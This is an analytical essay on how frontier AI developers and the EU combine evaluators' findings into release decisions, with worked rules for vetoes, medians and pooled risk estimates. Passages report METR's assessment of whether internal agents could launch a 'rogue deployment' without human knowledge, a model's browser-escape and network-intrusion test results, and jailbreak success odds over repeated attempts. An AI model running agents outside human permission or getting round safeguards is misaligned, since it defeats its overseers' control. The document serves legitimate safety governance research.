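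Anthropic also keeps the decision inside the company. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer," and required them to inform the board of directors before going ahead. If either could block a release alone, this was the strictest-evaluator rule applied to a panel of two. Outside reviewers such as METR can publicly criticize the company's risk reports but have no vote.

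*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers more kinds of risk than before. Under the February 2025 version, the company could make a model generally available only after an internal governance body had approved a safety case for each dangerous capability level the model had reached. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This resembles a veto for each capability, although one body may judge them all.

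### Europe's delayed veto

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice make the first decision themselves. Before they put a model on the market, they must judge whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarizes the company's approach under the code, has separate tiers for cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

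Judging the overall risk matters because four acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose each of the four areas carries an independent 0.4% chance of catastrophe. Evaluator B accepts the three-state release if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.77%, so B would accept each area on its own. Together the four areas carry a 1.6% chance, so B would reject the release.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so its power resembles a veto after release. If the Commission does nothing, the model stays available, whereas an ordinary strictest-evaluator rule would block the release until every evaluator accepted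 it. Restricting a hosted model after release can still prevent much of the harm, but the Commission can't retrieve copies of published weights.

| Procedure | Who assesses | Who can block | Who decides | Closest formal rule (an interpretation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Staff, outside testers and the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Leadership | One decision maker with advice |
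| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff and outside reviewers | Either of two officers, if both must agree | The two officers jointly | Strictest evaluator, with a panel of two |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Staff and outside testers | An internal governance body | The same body | A veto for each dangerous capability |
| European Union | The developer and outside evaluators, then possibly the Commission | The Commission, usually after release | The developer | One decision maker, with a delayed veto |

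### An invented disagreement

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Under one criterion, developers must state whether any notable disagreements arose over the results. For full credit, they must also summarize the disagreements and explain how they dealt with them. The paper illustrates this with a passage from an imaginary report, so the model, the people and the votes are all invented.

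In the example, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with the majority's reading of the results. One thinks observations from a study of novices justify a higher risk rating as a precaution. Another doubts that the safeguard tests predict what well-funded attackers could do, and wants four to six more weeks of testing. The third thinks the forecasts of the model's progress are too conservative, and wants to plan as if the model will cross the capability threshold within three months.

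Three outside experts then spend three days reviewing both positions. They support the existing Medium Risk rating by two to one, but call the minority's concerns "technically sound and requiring some redress." After two more days of discussion, the chief safety officer and the chief executive keep the rating but decide to re-evaluate the model sooner, monitor certain kinds of query more closely and consult biosecurity experts. The British and American government institutes receive all the positions and recommend nearly the same course.

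The rating matches the majority's judgment at each stage, as it would under the median, although two executives make the final decision. The minority's judgments influence the safeguards. If the only decision is whether to release a model, a dissenter either changes the outcome or has no effect. Changing the safeguards gives a dissenter some influence without anyone having to assign weights to the evaluators' judgments.

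A new safeguard can make the choice of rule irrelevant. Suppose that, in the three-state example, a safeguard would turn four-fifths of catastrophes into good outcomes but add 1 to the loss in every state. C's expected net loss would fall from 14.2 to −0.96, A's would be −7.85 and B's −5.74, so all three would accept. But if C thought the safeguard would prevent only two-thirds of catastrophes, C's expected net loss would be 1.73 and the disagreement would remain.

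The executives in the STREAM example don't order the extra weeks of testing, and the passage leaves open whether the three dissenters accept the compromise.

#### Counting test results

McCaslin and colleagues also invent a counting rule, which the imaginary developer shares with both government institutes before testing. The model gets the higher rating if it meets at least three of these five conditions:

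- It beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It causes a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stricter safeguards.

Committing to a rule before seeing the results makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But counting the conditions met, like taking a majority vote, ignores how far each result is from its threshold. A model that raised novices' performance by 80 points and let testers through every time would keep the lower rating if it narrowly missed the other three conditions.

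A count can also depend on how the developer scores each test. The table gives Astra's results on three of the biology tests in OpenAI's system card. The adjusted score treats every refusal as a success, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
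| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds one of the three thresholds on the ordinary scores and two on the adjusted scores, so a majority rule would give opposite answers depending on which scores it used. OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" and does not apply such a rule. It is also considering retiring the last two tests, because models may be becoming too capable for the tests to remain informative.

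### Agreement and disagreement in practice

#### Irregular and OpenAI on hardened targets

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The system card includes both findings. In OpenAI's own test, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser, but experts found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

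Irregular tested Astra on different tasks. In one, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but part of the browser's protection was off during the test, so a complete attack would have needed a further step. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Using the more alarming finding makes sense here even for a decision maker who isn't especially cautious. One confirmed success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the tester gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Averaging the two findings would treat the failed attempt as evidence against the confirmed success.

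The argument applies only to capabilities, and only when the success is genuine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training, so it built another test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Irregular's more reassuring finding did not lead OpenAI to lower the rating. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

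#### The AI Security Institute's support for the Critical rating

In December, the AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, concluded that its test results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. The institute had tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

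The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model, with its Critical rating, on November 17. The institute published its results on December 1, too late for publication to affect the launch, and they gave no reason to change the rating. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests, so someone could agree with it about what the model can do and still disagree with OpenAI about whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

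#### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment was not tied to a release decision, and METR plans to repeat it periodically instead of before each release. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

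The companies could not veto publication, but each could redact its own non-public information and could leave the project without METR announcing it. A decision maker who combined only the published findings could therefore miss the most worrying company.

#### Effects on decisions

SecureBio's warning about a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had a more direct effect, because OpenAI then supplied updated configurations. None of these evaluators blocked a release. An outside evaluator affected a release most clearly by getting the developer to change the model or its safeguards.

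### Rules for ordered categories

Most of the theory's rules use probabilities or net losses, but developers often report risk levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings for OpenAI's two November models. Both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for AI self-improvement. Critical is worse than High, but the ratings do not show how much worse.

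Averaging risk ratings requires knowing how far apart the levels are. Suppose three evaluators all rate one version of a model High, and rate another version Low, Low and Critical. If Low, High and Critical count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2 and 1.67, and the second version looks safer. If Critical counts as 10 instead, the second version averages 4 and looks more dangerous. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, so the order gives no reason to prefer either one.

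Rules that choose a rating by its rank avoid this problem. However we number the levels, the median is High for the first version and Low for the second, and the highest rating is High for the first and Critical for the second. The main objection to the median also doesn't apply, because convexity has no meaning for categories, which can't be averaged.

Moulin's phantom voters also become more useful with categories. Translation invariance ruled out finite phantoms for numerical scores, but it doesn't apply to ratings like "High", because adding 1 to them is meaningless. Two evaluators could therefore take the median of their two ratings and a phantom rating fixed at High. The result would be Critical only if both said Critical, Low only if both said Low, and High otherwise. High is then the default, and either evaluator can keep the result there by rating the risk High.

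All these methods require the evaluators to mean the same thing by each level. If their definitions differ, the decision maker can still ask each evaluator whether it would accept the release and then apply a veto or a vote.

When the ratings describe different parts of a danger, the way to combine them depends on whether one part alone could cause the harm. If either a cyberattack or a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, the overall rating should be at least as high as the higher of the two. If harm requires several things at once, the overall rating should be no higher than the lowest. METR's test of means, motive and opportunity is an example of the second case, because an agent without the means to make a rogue deployment robust can't do so, however strong its motive.

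A developer can turn ratings into a decision using a grid with capability levels on one side, safeguard grades on the other and a verdict in each square. To be monotonic, a grid that allows a release must also allow an otherwise identical one with a lower capability level or better safeguards. OpenAI's framework is roughly a grid with only two safeguard grades, sufficient and insufficient. Using more safeguard grades would make the level of assurance explicit without requiring anyone to invent probabilities.

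### What evaluators would have to report

Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Test reports seldom give either. For example, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, but that result doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, or how much damage a successful attack would cause.

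Even with a score for safeguards, estimating risk requires further assumptions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because other safeguards may catch the attacker, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

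Judgments written in prose create a similar problem, because an evaluator who "cannot rule out" a catastrophe might mean a probability of 0.1% or 10%. The two-state release, which gains 10 or loses 1,000, breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is just under 1%, so it would be accepted at 0.1% and rejected at 10%.

Better reporting under current standards would only partly solve this. STREAM's 28 criteria cover matters such as sample sizes, uncertainty in test scores and the time available to interpret results, but none requires reporting a probability of harm. McCaslin and colleagues observe that there is little consensus on how evaluation results should be used in decisions. The table lists the minimum evaluators would have to report for each kind of rule.

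| Rule | What each evaluator must report |
| --- | --- |
| A veto or a majority vote | Accept or reject, for the same version and conditions of access |
| Highest or median rating | A level that all the evaluators define in the same way |
| Average or set of weights | A risk score in a shared unit of net loss |
| Linear or geometric pool | Probabilities for a shared list of outcomes |
| Separate pooling of beliefs and values | Those probabilities, and the harm and benefit of each outcome |
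| Pooling before a test and updating afterward | Those probabilities, and how likely each test result is under each outcome |
| Inf-convolution | A way to score any share of the loss, such as a set of models with penalties |

A specialist in hacking tests may have no basis for estimating the total net loss from a release. It would be more reasonable to ask each evaluator for the part it knows about. Suppose a government agency expects 20 serious attempts at an attack, a safeguard tester thinks 5% will get past the protections, and a cyber laboratory thinks 0.5% of the attempts that get through will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the three figures gives an expected 0.005 catastrophes. An expected number this small is almost the same as the probability of a catastrophe, so the result is close to B's probability of 0.005.

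Some evaluators would object that exact figures like these imply more knowledge than anyone has. They could give ranges instead. If each of the three estimates might be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.135. That range contains A's, B's and C's probabilities, so it would not settle their disagreement. But it would give the decision maker a set of priors to work with and a way to check which of the three estimates most needs better evidence.
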